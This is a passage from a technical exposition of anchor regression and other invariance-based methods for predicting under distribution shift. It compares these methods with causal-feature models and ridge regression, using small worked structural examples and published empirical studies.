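where n is the number of training observations, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and shifted data, which measure how much the data reveal about each combination of coefficients. The trace is large when the shifted data vary most in directions in which the training data barely varied. This error disappears as n grows.

Robustness can also increase error on unshifted data without bringing any benefit, if future shifts lie in directions in which the training environments never differed. Kostin and colleagues show that when all test-time shifts are of this kind, the worst-case errors of anchor regression and OLS grow at the same rate with the size of the shift. If the shifts are also small, OLS is the best possible choice.

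### When the causal coefficient is not robust

In the worked example, the coefficient that ignores all shifts is also the causal effect. It is tempting to conclude that the causal model is always the robust one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that this fails when the anchor moves the hidden confounder:

H ← A + ε₃

X ← H + ε₁

Y ← X + 2H + ε₂

Bike rentals are an example of this kind of system. Y is the number of rentals, X is the temperature and H is the humidity, which nobody recorded. The training data come from two periods that differ in humidity, so it makes sense to want predictions that hold up when humidity changes again.

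The causal effect of X on Y is still 1. The residual is now (3 − b)H + (1 − b)ε₁ + ε₂. Write d = 3 − b, and let a shift intervention replace A with t in the equation for H. The error is then

d²t² + 2d² − 4d + 5

which is the earlier formula with d in place of c. All the errors in the table therefore carry over, but the coefficients behind them are now 2, 2.33, 2.71 and 3. The causal coefficient is not among them. It has d = 2, which gives an error of 4t² + 5:

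| | Causal coefficient | OLS | Anchor regression, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 5.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 |
| Training distribution | 9.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| t = 1.8 | 17.96 | 4.66 | 4.28 |
| t = 4 | 69.00 | 10.33 | 5.33 |

The gap between the causal coefficient and OLS widens as the shift grows. When H rises by one unit, X rises by 1 and Y by 3, but the causal model raises its prediction by only 1. The causal model correctly describes the effect of changing X alone, but in this system X and Y both change with H.

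The robust coefficient depends on what shifts as well as on the true causal effect, so an analyst who knew only the causal effect could not tell which coefficient is robust. The anchor can reveal what shifts even if the analyst does not know which variable the anchor affects.

### Causal features on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the hope that causal models would predict better in new environments, using real data from 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they sorted the features by their likely causal relation to the outcome. In predicting diabetes, for example, they classed education and former smoking as causal, obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain, and hypertension as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes causes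 it. They then trained models on the causal features alone, on the causal and arguably causal features together, and on all the features, and tested them in environments absent from training.

In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within statistical error, both on the training distribution and in the new environments. In seven tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less in the new environments than the accuracy of models with only the causal features. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environments. The main results are based on 42,000 trained models, and another 468,000 were used for checks such as removing a single feature in case it had been misclassified.

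This result is partly due to discarding too much information. For two tasks based on intensive-care records, the causal set contained 5 of the 7,491 features, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. The wider set is a fairer test, and its drop in accuracy between environments was indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 of 16 tasks, so leaving out the remaining features brought no visible gain in robustness.

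Algorithms that search for causes automatically did not help either. Invariant causal prediction, which looks for sets of covariates whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment, returned causes in only one of six tasks. This may be because the environments affected the outcome directly. Bühlmann explains that in this case, given enough data, the method rejects every set of covariates and returns nothing.

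Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, but they do not claim to refute the theory. Their simulations confirm that causal features predict better only after a strong shift. They did not test anchor regression, which keeps all the covariates and changes only their weights. Their result is a warning about the extreme end of the trade-off, where the analyst gives up the most accuracy on unshifted data to protect against shifts that may never come.

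### Why non-causal features can help

One explanation is that non-causal features carry information about hidden confounders. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on eight of the same tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two of their methods:

| | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
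| Boosted trees, same distribution | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Boosted trees, new environments | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network, same distribution | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Neural network, new environments | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the arguably causal features. Adding the other features raised the neural network's accuracy by 1.7 points on familiar data but lowered it by about half a point in new environments. This is consistent with a trade-off, but the difference is small and the averages come from five random settings per method, without tuning.

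The small system from the start of the section can show how a non-causal feature could lower the price of robustness. Suppose the analyst also observes Z = H + ε₄, a noisy measurement of the confounder with noise variance 1. Z has no effect on Y, so a strictly causal model would leave it out. With Z included, the IV limit keeps a coefficient of 1 on X and gives Z a coefficient of 1 as well:

| | OLS, training distribution | Fully invariant fit, any shift in X | Price of invariance |
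|---|---|---|---|
| X only | 3.67 | 5.00 | 1.33 |
| X and Z | 2.60 | 3.00 | 0.40 |

The invariant fit with Z beats OLS without Z at every size of shift in X, because Z supplies the information about H that OLS had to get from X. Reddy and colleagues likewise conclude in *When Shifts Happen* (2026), a later presentation of their work, that non-causal covariates help approximate invariance.

Hidden confounding is a less certain explanation for the results on real data. In every dataset, Reddy and colleagues found shifts in the features, the outcome and the relationship between them. Shifting confounders would produce this pattern, but so would other changes, such as food stamp eligibility rules that differ between states.

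Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, criticise how Nastl and Hardt chose their features. They looked at the three datasets with the largest gaps between the causal and full models. Many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race when predicting income, had the least stable relationships with the outcome, while the relationships for many non-causal features barely changed. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured confounders were present, so Nastl and Hardt tested whether the assumptions held rather than whether causal predictors generalise better. This is a reasonable defence of the theory but not much help in practice, because Nastl and Hardt had consulted the research literature and a medical practitioner, and most analysts would not do better at finding the stable features.

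Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal model wins. The outcome depends on a causal feature x and on a group of non-causal features r:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

In training, s = 1. The model with all the features predicts better if s stays at 1, and the causal model predicts better if s changes to −1. The effect does not have to reverse for the causal model to do better. If x and r are independent and the training set is large, the error above the noise level is proportional to (s − 1)² for the full model and to s² for the causal one. The causal model therefore predicts better once s falls below 0.5, when the non-causal features have lost more than half of their training effect.

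Such a loss is plausible where an institution changes how it records or acts on its data. Nastl and Hardt themselves name two medical problems where earlier research suggests that causal methods might help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

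## What it can mean for residuals to be stable

So far, a stable residual has meant one that is uncorrelated with the anchor. Other methods have different requirements, such as the same mean residual at every value of the anchor, or the same total error at every hospital. In the linear model behind anchor regression, one set of coefficients can meet all these requirements. There, the residual is the sum of noise and shift, so coefficients that cancel the shift leave only noise, which is independent of the anchor. When the system is nonlinear or noise levels differ between environments, coefficients that meet one requirement may fail another.

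In this example, the anchor equals −1, 0 or 1 equally often. The table lists three sets of residuals. Where a cell gives two values without probabilities, they are equally likely.

| Residuals at A = −1 | Residuals at A = 0 | Residuals at A = 1 | Uncorrelated with A | Same mean | Same mean square | Same distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | −3 or −1 | 0 or 2 | yes | no | no | no |
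| −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 | −2 or 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 | 2 (probability 0.2) or −0.5 (probability 0.8) | yes | yes | yes | no |

The order from weak to strong is only approximate. For example, residuals can have the same mean square everywhere but different means. The table omits one further condition, equal covariance between residuals and covariates, because it also depends on the covariates.

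### Uncorrelated with the anchor

Anchor regression pushes the residuals towards zero correlation with the anchor. Durand, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation*, express the method's worst-case guarantee as a bound on a covariance matrix. If the mean squared shift along every direction is at most γ times its training value, with γ at least 1, the covariance matrix of X and Y after the shift is at most

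Σ + (γ − 1)Σ_A

where Σ is the training covariance matrix and Σ_A is the part of it that the anchor explains. The squared error of a linear model depends on the data only through this matrix, so a bound on the matrix is also a bound on the error. The same penalty therefore works for other methods based on the covariance matrix, such as partial least squares and reduced-rank regression.

This condition fails when the residuals depend nonlinearly on the anchor. Suppose the mean residual in the climate example is 0.01A² plus a constant, where A is the change in the solar constant. If warm and cool suns are equally common in training, the residuals are uncorrelated with A and the penalty is zero for every γ. But the mean residual is 0.36 higher than under a normal sun when A is 6, and 6.25 higher when A is 25.

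### The same mean at every value of the anchor

Residuals are mean independent of the anchor if E[R | A = a] is the same for every value a. To achieve this, Székely and colleagues add functions of the anchor, such as A² and |A|, as extra anchors. The anchor-explained part can then be a nonlinear function of A. As the analyst adds more functions, this part approaches E[R | A], and the second term of the objective approaches γ times the variance of E[R | A].

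They connect this variance to the correlation ratio, which the mathematician Alfréd Rényi studied in 1959. Its square is the share of the residual variance that the best possible function of the anchor explains:

η² = Var(E[R | A]) / Var(R)

In the first row of the table, the mean residuals are 1, −2 and 1. Their variance is 2 and the total variance is 3, so η² is 2/3, although the correlation is 0. The ratio is zero exactly when the residuals are mean independent of the anchor.

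When the anchors are environment labels, such as hospital labels, residuals that are uncorrelated with every label already have the same mean in every environment. Requiring the residuals to be uncorrelated with functions of the anchor as well therefore makes a difference only for numerical anchors, such as solar forcing.

If the system is linear in A and A² together, the worst-case guarantee of anchor regression holds with both as anchors. The guarantee then also covers larger shifts in the directions in which A² moved the system. But a curve that fits for A between −6 and 6 may not fit out to 25. Each extra function of A used as an anchor also adds a constraint on the coefficients, which can worsen the training fit.

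Using too many functions makes the penalty useless in a finite sample. If there are as many independent functions as observations, a linear combination of them reproduces the residuals exactly. The objective is then γ times the sum of squared residuals, so minimizing it gives the OLS fit.

Mean independence also ignores changes in spread, as the second row of the table shows.

### The same covariance with the covariates

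A third group of methods requires the covariance between the residuals and each covariate to be the same in every environment, but not necessarily zero.

Suppose the small system from the earlier sections has two equally large environments. In the first, the reference environment, A is always 0. In the second, A varies with mean 0 and variance 2. The mean residual is zero in both environments for every coefficient, so anchor regression with environment labels returns OLS whatever γ is. The second moments do differ, however:

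| | Reference environment | Shifted environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[X²] | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| E[XY] | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Ratio (slope) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Dividing the difference in E[XY] between the two environments by the difference in E[X²] gives the causal effect of 1. This requires both environments, because the hidden confounder adds 2 to E[XY] in each and subtraction removes that contribution. With b = 1, the covariance between X and the residual is 2 in both environments. With the pooled OLS coefficient of 5/3, the covariance is 2/3 in one environment and −2/3 in the other.

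The estimator that uses this subtraction is called the causal Dantzig. With several covariates, it solves Gβ = Z, where G and Z are the differences in E[XXᵀ] and E[XY] between the two environments. The solution is unique only if the environments differ along every direction of the covariates.

Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, turn this estimator into a penalty. With R₀ and R₁ for the mean squared errors in the reference and shifted environments, they minimise

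½(R₀ + R₁) + (λ/2)(R₁ − R₀)

Here λ is the strength of the invariance penalty, not of ridge. At λ = 0 the fit is OLS on both environments, and as λ grows it approaches the causal Dantzig. For λ ≥ 1, the objective equals the worst-case error over shifts whose mean square in every direction is at most (1 + λ)/2 times that in the shifted environment. In the example, λ = 4 gives a coefficient of 1.29, the same as anchor regression gave with γ = 5 when the shifts were in the mean.

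Kania and Wit's method needs no measured anchor, and it still works when the shifts affect only some covariates. But it assumes that no shift acts directly on the outcome and that the distribution of the noise, including the part from hidden confounders, does not change.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, remove both restrictions. Their method, Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), works with any number of environments and minimises

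R₀ + γ Σ wₑ(Rₑ − R₀)

where wₑ is the weight of environment e. At γ = 0 the fit is OLS on the reference environment alone, and at γ = 1 it is OLS on all of them. The name refers to the gradient of the error with respect to the coefficients, which is −2E[XR]. Equal gradients therefore mean equal covariances. For large γ, DRIG matches the weighted average of these covariances to the covariance in the reference environment. Invariant risk minimisation, by contrast, looks for a predictor that is optimal in every environment, which would make the covariances zero.

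DRIG is identical to anchor regression when environments differ only in their means. Shen and colleagues prove that when the variances differ too, DRIG protects against shifts in strictly more directions. This requires assuming that the noise and shifts together have their smallest mean square, along every direction, in the reference environment. Untreated cells in a laboratory experiment plausibly meet this condition, but in a group of hospitals there may be none that does. A looser version of the assumption requires only a group of environments with sufficiently weaker shifts than the rest.

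### A guarantee without a causal model

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* removes the need for a reference environment and for any structural model. It again uses two environments, with errors R₁ and R₂, and a solution β* of Gβ = Z. Without a reference environment, G can be positive in some directions and negative in others, so the difference in errors may have no minimum. The method therefore replaces the eigenvalues of G by their absolute values, which gives a matrix G⁺. The worst-case identity is

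sup Rₑ(β) = ½[R₁(β) + R₂(β)] + (γ/2)(β − β*)ᵀG⁺(β − β*)

Here γ = 0 gives OLS with equal weight on both environments. The supremum is over every distribution of X and Y whose second-moment matrix is at most

½(M₁ + M₂) + (γ/2)M⁺

where M₁ and M₂ are the second-moment matrices of the training environments and M⁺ is the matrix that generates the quadratic penalty. The identity requires only finite second moments and a solution β*. It holds because the error of a linear predictor is a quadratic form in the second-moment matrix. The largest permitted matrix therefore gives the largest error, and some distribution has exactly that matrix.

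The identity holds so generally because the assumption about future shifts is now part of the set's definition. At β = β* the last term is zero, so for every distribution in the set, the error of β* is at most its average over the two training environments. The set therefore excludes a training environment where β* has a higher error than in the other, however large γ is. A new hospital with much noisier measurements could fall outside the set for the same reason.

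The stable coefficients also need not be causal. In one simulated example, X₁ raises Y, Y lowers X₂, and a hidden confounder affects X₁ and Y. The causal coefficients for predicting Y are (1, 0), since X₂ is only an effect of Y. The second environment adds 2 to X₁, 1 to X₂ and 3 to Y on average. As γ grows, the coefficients estimated from a sample approach (0.44, −0.92).

The stable predictor uses X₂ because X₂ responds when something shifts Y directly. If Y rises by 1, X₂ falls by 1 and the prediction rises by 0.92, so the residual rises by only 0.08. The causal predictor's prediction doesn't change, so its residual rises by the full 1. Under all three average shifts together, the mean residual is 3 for the causal coefficients and 0.44 for the stable ones.

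The two sets of coefficients would agree if the mean of Y given its direct causes were linear and the same in every environment, the causal residual had the same covariance with every covariate in both environments, and G were invertible. The direct shift in Y violates the second condition because it changes the covariance between the causal residual and X₂.

### The same total error in every environment

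Other methods compare only the total error of each environment. V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) penalises the variance of the errors across environments. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the largest of them. Londschien explains their main weakness with the identity

Rₑ(b) = μₑ(b)² + σₑ²(b)

where μₑ(b) is the mean residual in environment e and σₑ²(b) is the variance around it. The first term measures how strongly a shift affects the predictions. The second includes noise that no model can predict, so an environment can have a high total error simply because it is noisy.

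For example, suppose the small system has three equally large environments, with A equal to 4 in the first, −4 in the second and 0 in the third. In the third, the noise in Y also has variance 30 instead of 1, perhaps because a less precise laboratory measured Y. The last column gives the error in a new environment with A = 12 and the usual noise.

| | Coefficient | Error at A = ±4 | Error in the noisy environment | Error at A = 12 |
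|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.16 | 4.82 | 33.42 | 8.01 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.04 | 4.88 | 33.86 | 5.05 |
| GroupDRO | 2.00 | 19.00 | 32.00 | 147.00 |
| V-REx, very large penalty | 2.35 | 32.24 | 32.24 | 264.24 |

GroupDRO fits the noisy environment as well as possible, because that environment has a larger error than the shifted ones even at its best fit. Compared with OLS, this lowers the error in the noisy environment by 4% but roughly quadruples the error in the shifted environments. V-REx equalises the errors by raising those in the shifted environments to the level of the noisy one. Both methods are less robust to shifts in X than OLS.

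Two environments can also have equal total errors but opposite biases. In the original small system, where A is 1 or −1, the two environments have the same error at every value of the coefficient. The V-REx penalty is therefore always zero, and both methods return OLS, although its mean residual is −2/3 in one environment and 2/3 in the other.

Comparing total errors makes more sense when noise levels are similar, or when the aim is to limit the error at the worst-served hospital, whatever its cause. The analyst can also subtract the lowest achievable error in each environment from the model's error there. In the example above, this removes the effect of the extra noise in Y. Londschien points out that this subtraction is not enough when the covariates are noisier in some environments, because the resulting variance depends on the coefficients.

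### Penalising only the worst mean residuals

Londschien's own proposal keeps the focus on bad environments but applies it only to their mean residuals. The method, CVaR anchor regression, is named after conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction α of cases. It minimises

Σ wₑσₑ²(b) + γ CVaR_α(μₑ(b)²)

At α = 1 this is ordinary anchor regression. At α = 0.1 the penalty is each environment's squared mean residual, averaged over the worst environments that make up 10% of the data.

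His first example is the one with common shifts of 1 in the first covariate and rare shifts of 3 in the second. Each covariate also contains its own hidden confounder, and the outcome is the sum of the two confounders plus noise. The noise in the outcome has variance 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones. Ordinary anchor regression needs γ of at least 10 to cover the rare shifts, whereas the new method with α = 0.1 covers them at γ = 1. Solving the example exactly gives these coefficients and errors:

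| | Coefficients | Error in common environments | Error in rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| GroupDRO | 0.34, 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

OLS has nearly the same total error in both kinds of environment, because the extra noise in the common environments offsets the larger shifts in the rare ones. GroupDRO therefore hardly changes the fit. Anchor regression with γ = 10 shrinks both coefficients equally, although only the second covariate ever shifted by 3. CVaR anchor regression mainly shrinks the second coefficient and has lower errors than anchor regression in both kinds of environment.

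The robustness sets differ in the same way. For anchor regression with γ = 10, the set is a circle of radius 3, with an area of about 28. For the new method, it is a diamond whose corners are the training shifts, with an area of 6.

The improvement depends on the shape of the shifts. If the shifts already follow an ellipsoid, ordinary anchor regression with a suitable γ gives the same coefficients with less sampling error, because it uses all the environments to estimate the penalty. In small samples, small or noisy environments can also fall in the worst 10% even if their true mean residuals are small, because sampling error biases their squared mean residuals upward.

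### Full independence

If the residuals are fully independent of the anchor, their whole distribution, including its spread, skewness and extremes, is the same at every value of the anchor. The residuals of the causal coefficients have this property in Kania and Wit's model, because the shifts never act directly on the outcome and the outcome's noise never changes.

A penalty for full independence has to detect every kind of dependence between the residuals and the anchor. It can use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which with suitable settings is zero only when two variables are independent. Such a penalty protects against changes in how often each value of the anchor occurs, as long as the distribution of the residuals at each value stays the same. This protection covers squared error and other quantities, such as how often errors exceed a given size.

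This requirement is too strict for most prediction problems. If one hospital has noisier equipment, there may be no coefficients with fully independent residuals, and even the correct causal model can fail the test. A strong penalty may then worsen the predictions at the other hospitals until their errors are as scattered as those at the noisy hospital, as V-REx did above. Independence over the training values of the anchor also doesn't guarantee anything at more extreme values unless the analyst assumes a structural model.

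### Anchors with measurement error

All these conditions are harder to check when the analyst observes the anchor only through a noisy proxy. Oberst and colleagues showed that anchor regression then protects against smaller shifts for the same γ, and that a second proxy can correct this. The reason is easiest to see with one anchor A of variance 1 and a proxy W equal to A plus independent noise. The anchor-explained part of the residuals, computed from W, has mean square

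E[RW]²/E[W²]

The noise leaves E[RW] unchanged but raises E[W²]. If the noise also has variance 1, E[W²] is 2 instead of 1, and the penalty is half as large as it should be. With a second proxy Z, whose noise is independent of the first, the analyst can use

E[RW]E[RZ]/E[ZW]

instead. The two noises are uncorrelated, so E[ZW] equals the variance of A and the penalty has the correct size. This fails if one proxy measures only income and the other only education, because neither can then reveal how noisy the other is.

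If the proxy responds to every part of the anchor, then with unlimited data, noise in the proxy does not change the fully invariant fit, because the penalty computed from the proxy is zero exactly when the true penalty is zero. The noise does matter at finite γ, where the analyst wants protection against shifts of a particular size.

### Anchors with weak effects

An accurately measured anchor can also be uninformative, if it barely moves the covariates. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, simulated such a case:

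Y ← 2X₁ + noise

X₂ ← 0.5Y + noise + 0.3A

Here A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The causal coefficients are (2, 0), but X₂ helps predict Y in training. In the test data, the effect of Y on X₂ is different, for example reversed in sign. Such changes are not shift interventions, so anchor regression's guarantee does not cover them. A model is robust to them only if its coefficient on X₂ is close to zero.

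With unlimited data, the anchor regression coefficients would converge slowly to the causal ones as γ grows. The coefficient on X₂ would be 0.60 for OLS, 0.56 at γ = 5 and 0.22 at γ = 100. In a finite sample, such large values of γ amplify chance correlations between the anchor and the noise.

Yang and colleagues compared both methods with a new one that needs no anchor. If the outcome is a causal function plus independent noise, that function's average squared error is the same for low and high predictions. The method therefore creates synthetic environments by giving more weight to observations with low predictions, and penalises differences in total error between these environments. A second version applies the penalty separately at each value of the anchor.

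| | Largest error over the three test shifts | Distance from causal coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 13.85 | 0.856 |
| DRIG | 12.68 | 0.802 |
| Anchor regression | 6.56 | 0.370 |
| Synthetic environments, no anchor | 4.22 | 0.053 |
| Synthetic environments, with anchor | 4.11 | 0.035 |
| Causal coefficients | 4.01 | 0 |

DRIG probably does worse than anchor regression here because it has to detect the anchor's small effect in differences between total errors, which vary a lot by chance. Yang and colleagues chose every method's penalty strength by its error on the test shifts, an advantage that an analyst would lack.

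The design also suits the new method because the noise in both equations clusters around two values, which makes the non-causal fit detectable. If all the variables were jointly Gaussian, OLS errors would also be equally large for low and high predictions, and the penalty would have no effect. Even without Gaussian data, recovering the causal function from a single dataset depends on a further assumption about the noise that generally cannot be tested from the data.

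Yang and colleagues also measured how much this stability increased error on unshifted data, using the same design without the anchor. The error rose 40%, from 2.86 with OLS to 4.01 with the new method.

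## When the invariance penalty can beat ridge regression on held-out data

A larger γ or a ridge penalty can improve on OLS only if the training sample is finite or the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Even then, a larger γ may beat OLS without beating ridge, which also changes the OLS coefficients, sometimes in the same direction.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved the worst-case theorem used below, and Londschien derived the variance formula. Results credited to a named paper are published. The comparisons between the invariance and ridge penalties are new calculations, mostly in systems small enough to solve exactly.

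### Shifts larger than those in training

Write W(b) for the mean square of the part of the residual that the anchor does not explain, and B(b) for the mean square of the part that it does. Suppose that the average squared shift in the test data is τ times its training value along every direction. By the argument that proves the worst-case theorem, the test error is then

W(b) + τB(b)

This is the anchor regression objective with γ = τ, so the best γ is τ. If the test shifts are as large as those in training, τ is 1 and OLS is best. If they are smaller, the best γ is below 1.

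It also matters what happens near γ = 1, since an analyst rarely knows τ. At the anchor regression solution the slopes of W and γB cancel, so as γ changes, W changes by −γ times the change in B. The slope of the test error is therefore

(τ − γ) × dB/dγ

Raising γ never increases B, so test error falls until γ reaches τ and rises after that. A small increase above γ = 1 helps only if τ exceeds 1, and it has no effect if the coefficients are the same at every γ.

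A γ larger than τ often still beats OLS. In the small system with one anchor and one hidden confounder, any γ between 1 and 4 beats OLS when τ = 2. The range extends to 13 when τ = 3, and when τ is 4 or more, every γ above 1 beats OLS.

Since τ is an average, a few extreme environments can justify a larger γ. If 90% of new environments have shifts of the training size and 10% have squared shifts 20 times as large, τ is 2.9. The result depends on the shifts having the same shape as in training.

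New environments from the same population as the training ones are also slightly more extreme than the training data suggest. With K equally large training environments, the average squared distance of their shifts from their own mean is (K − 1)/K times the population variance. For a new environment, the expected squared distance from that mean is (K + 1)/K times the population variance. The ratio is

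τ = (K + 1)/(K − 1)

which is 1.5 for five hospitals and 1.1 for twenty. This is a reason to set γ a little above 1 when environments are few, although estimation error can outweigh it.

### Shrinking towards zero or towards the IV solution

Ridge regression pulls coefficients towards zero, and the anchor penalty pulls them towards the IV solution. When the OLS coefficient is too large, both can move it in the right direction.

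In the small system, OLS gives X a coefficient of 1.67, while the causal effect is 1. With unlimited data, the ridge coefficient is 5/(3 + λ), where λ is the penalty per observation. For a shift of t = 1.8, the best coefficient is 1.38, which anchor regression reaches at γ = t² = 3.24 and ridge at λ = 0.62. Both then have an error of 4.24, compared with 4.66 for OLS. In this system, anchor regression has no advantage over a well-tuned ridge regression, however large the shift.

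Now reverse the confounder's effect on the outcome:

X ← A + H + ε₁

Y ← X − 2H + ε₂

An example is predicting blood pressure from the dose of a vasopressor. Sicker patients receive more of the drug but start with lower blood pressure, so OLS underestimates the drug's effect. In the reversed system, the OLS coefficient is 0.33, although the causal effect is still 1. For t = 1.8, the best coefficient is 0.62.

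| | Coefficient, original system | Error at t = 1.8 | Coefficient, reversed system | Error at t = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.67 | 4.66 | 0.33 | 4.66 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.62 | 1.38 | 4.24 | 0.28 | 4.85 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 3.24 | 1.38 | 4.24 | 0.62 | 4.24 |
| IV solution | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

In the reversed system, the ridge coefficient is 1/(3 + λ), which is at most 1/3 for non-negative λ. Every positive λ shrinks the coefficient and increases the error, so ridge does best at λ = 0, where it is the same as OLS and has an error of 4.66. Anchor regression has an error of 4.24. To match that, ridge would need λ = −1.38, which would enlarge the coefficient instead of shrinking it.

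Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, worked out when the best ridge penalty λ is negative as the numbers of covariates and observations grow in proportion. With fewer covariates than observations, a shift in the covariates alone never makes the best λ negative, but a change in the relationship between covariates and outcome can. This happens if there is little noise and the best coefficients for the test data point in the same direction as the training ones but are larger. In one of their illustrations the test coefficients are twice the training ones, close to the ratio of 0.62 to 0.33 in the reversed system.

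Patil and colleagues also found that the best penalty can be negative on real data, in a regression that predicted a handwritten digit's value from its image. They shifted the test data by leaving out certain digits. The best λ was 1.03 with no shift, 0.48 without the fours, 0 without the threes and fours, and −0.48 without the twos, threes and fours.

When there are more covariates than observations, as can happen with temperature maps, even a shift in the covariates alone can make the best λ negative. But if the true coefficients are random and have no preferred direction, such a shift doesn't affect the best λ, which depends only on the ratio of covariates to observations and the signal-to-noise ratio. An analyst could then tune λ on unshifted data.

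An analyst with only unshifted data generally cannot tell whether the coefficients are too large or too small for the shifted data, but a good anchor provides this information. In the training data for the reversed system, the average OLS residual is 2/3 when A = 1 and −2/3 when A = −1. The predictions therefore respond too weakly to the anchor's effect on X, so the penalty raises the coefficient.

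Ridge also does worse than anchor regression when only some covariates are confounded. Suppose the original system also has a second covariate with variance 1 that is independent of everything else and raises Y by 2 per unit. Its OLS coefficient is already right. Anchor regression doesn't change that coefficient and still reaches an error of 4.24 at t = 1.8. Ridge has to shrink both coefficients with the same λ, so its lowest error is 4.52, at λ = 0.20. Even when the analyst tunes λ on the shifted data, ridge achieves only a third of anchor regression's improvement over OLS.

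### What ridge regression protects against

The measurement-error result of Rothenhäusler and colleagues explains why ridge pulls coefficients towards zero. Independent noise in a recorded covariate does not affect the outcome, so predictions that follow the noise become worse, and a smaller coefficient reduces this error. But when a shift intervention changes the covariate itself, the outcome changes by the causal effect, which a coefficient of zero would miss.

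Recent work on adversarial regression extends this to perturbations that are not random. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study an adversary who may change the covariates of each training observation but not its outcome. If each change can have length at most δ, the worst-case error is the average of

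(|residual| + δ‖b‖)²

where the size of the coefficients, ‖b‖, is measured in the norm dual to the one that limits the changes. For Euclidean length, both norms are Euclidean.

The adversary can also have a shared budget, so that only the average squared length of the changes is at most δ². The worst case is then

(RMSE + δ‖b‖)²

where RMSE is the root mean squared error on the training data. With Euclidean length, setting the slope to zero shows that the minimiser is also a ridge solution, with λ = δ × RMSE/‖b‖, provided that neither RMSE nor ‖b‖ is zero there. Ridge regression therefore protects against changes of limited average length in any direction, as long as the outcome does not change with them.

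A related guarantee covers changes to the outcome too. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, let the test distribution be any distribution within 2-Wasserstein distance ε of the training one. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square amount by which one must move the observations to turn one distribution into the other. They measure regret, which is a model's test error minus that of the best linear model for the test distribution. With a single outcome, the penalty they recommend is ridge with λ = ε². Its regret is at most a constant times κε², where

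κ = 1 + ‖β‖² + σ²/s

Here β and σ² are the coefficients and residual variance of the best linear model for the training distribution, and s is the smallest variance of the covariates along any direction. Nietert and Kuhn prove that, over all problems with κ up to a given value, no method can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor. The regret of OLS, by contrast, can be arbitrarily large.

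This is consistent with the reversed system, where every positive λ is harmful, because Nietert and Kuhn's set contains all shifts of a given size, including those for which the OLS coefficient is too large. An analyst who knows only the size of the coming shift has good reason to use ridge. Anchor regression can do better when the training environments also indicate the shift's direction, and worse when they indicate the wrong direction.

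Ridge can even reduce the error caused by confounding. Regression coefficients can differ from the true effects because the noise is correlated with the covariates by chance in a finite sample, or because a hidden confounder makes the error term correlated with them even with unlimited data. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, an earlier paper with the same title as Kania and Wit's, proves that the two resulting errors in the coefficients have the same distribution if the confounders' effects are drawn at random in a suitable way. Ridge then reduces both in the same way, so a positive λ remains useful with unlimited data.

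For example, if the sign of the confounder's effect in the small system is drawn at random, the OLS coefficient is 1.67 half the time and 0.33 the other half, so its average squared distance from the causal effect is 0.44. Ridge with λ = 1.33, the value from Janzing's formula, lowers the average to 0.31. But the gain comes entirely from the original system, where the squared distance falls from 0.44 to 0.02. With the sign reversed, it rises to 0.59.

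Ordinary cross-validation cannot find this λ, because it selects zero when given unlimited data from one distribution. Janzing instead estimates the strength of confounding from the direction of the OLS coefficient vector. Under his assumptions, strong confounding concentrates the coefficient vector in directions along which the covariates vary little. He asks readers not to quote the result without its strong assumptions. Those assumptions are hard to defend for hospital data, where doctors choose treatments deliberately.

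*Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022) follows up on this work for problems with many covariates. Under a standard assumption that causal mechanisms are independent, estimating causal effects requires a larger ridge penalty than predicting on unshifted data. If the paper's measure of confounding strength is negative, the best penalty is smaller instead and can be below zero, much as in the reversed system. If confounding is strong enough, the best penalty is infinite, which means ignoring the data.

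### How a larger γ changes ridge's shrinkage

When an analyst uses both penalties, raising γ also changes the effect of the ridge penalty, because the ridge regression is fitted to transformed data in which the anchor-explained variance of each covariate is multiplied by γ.

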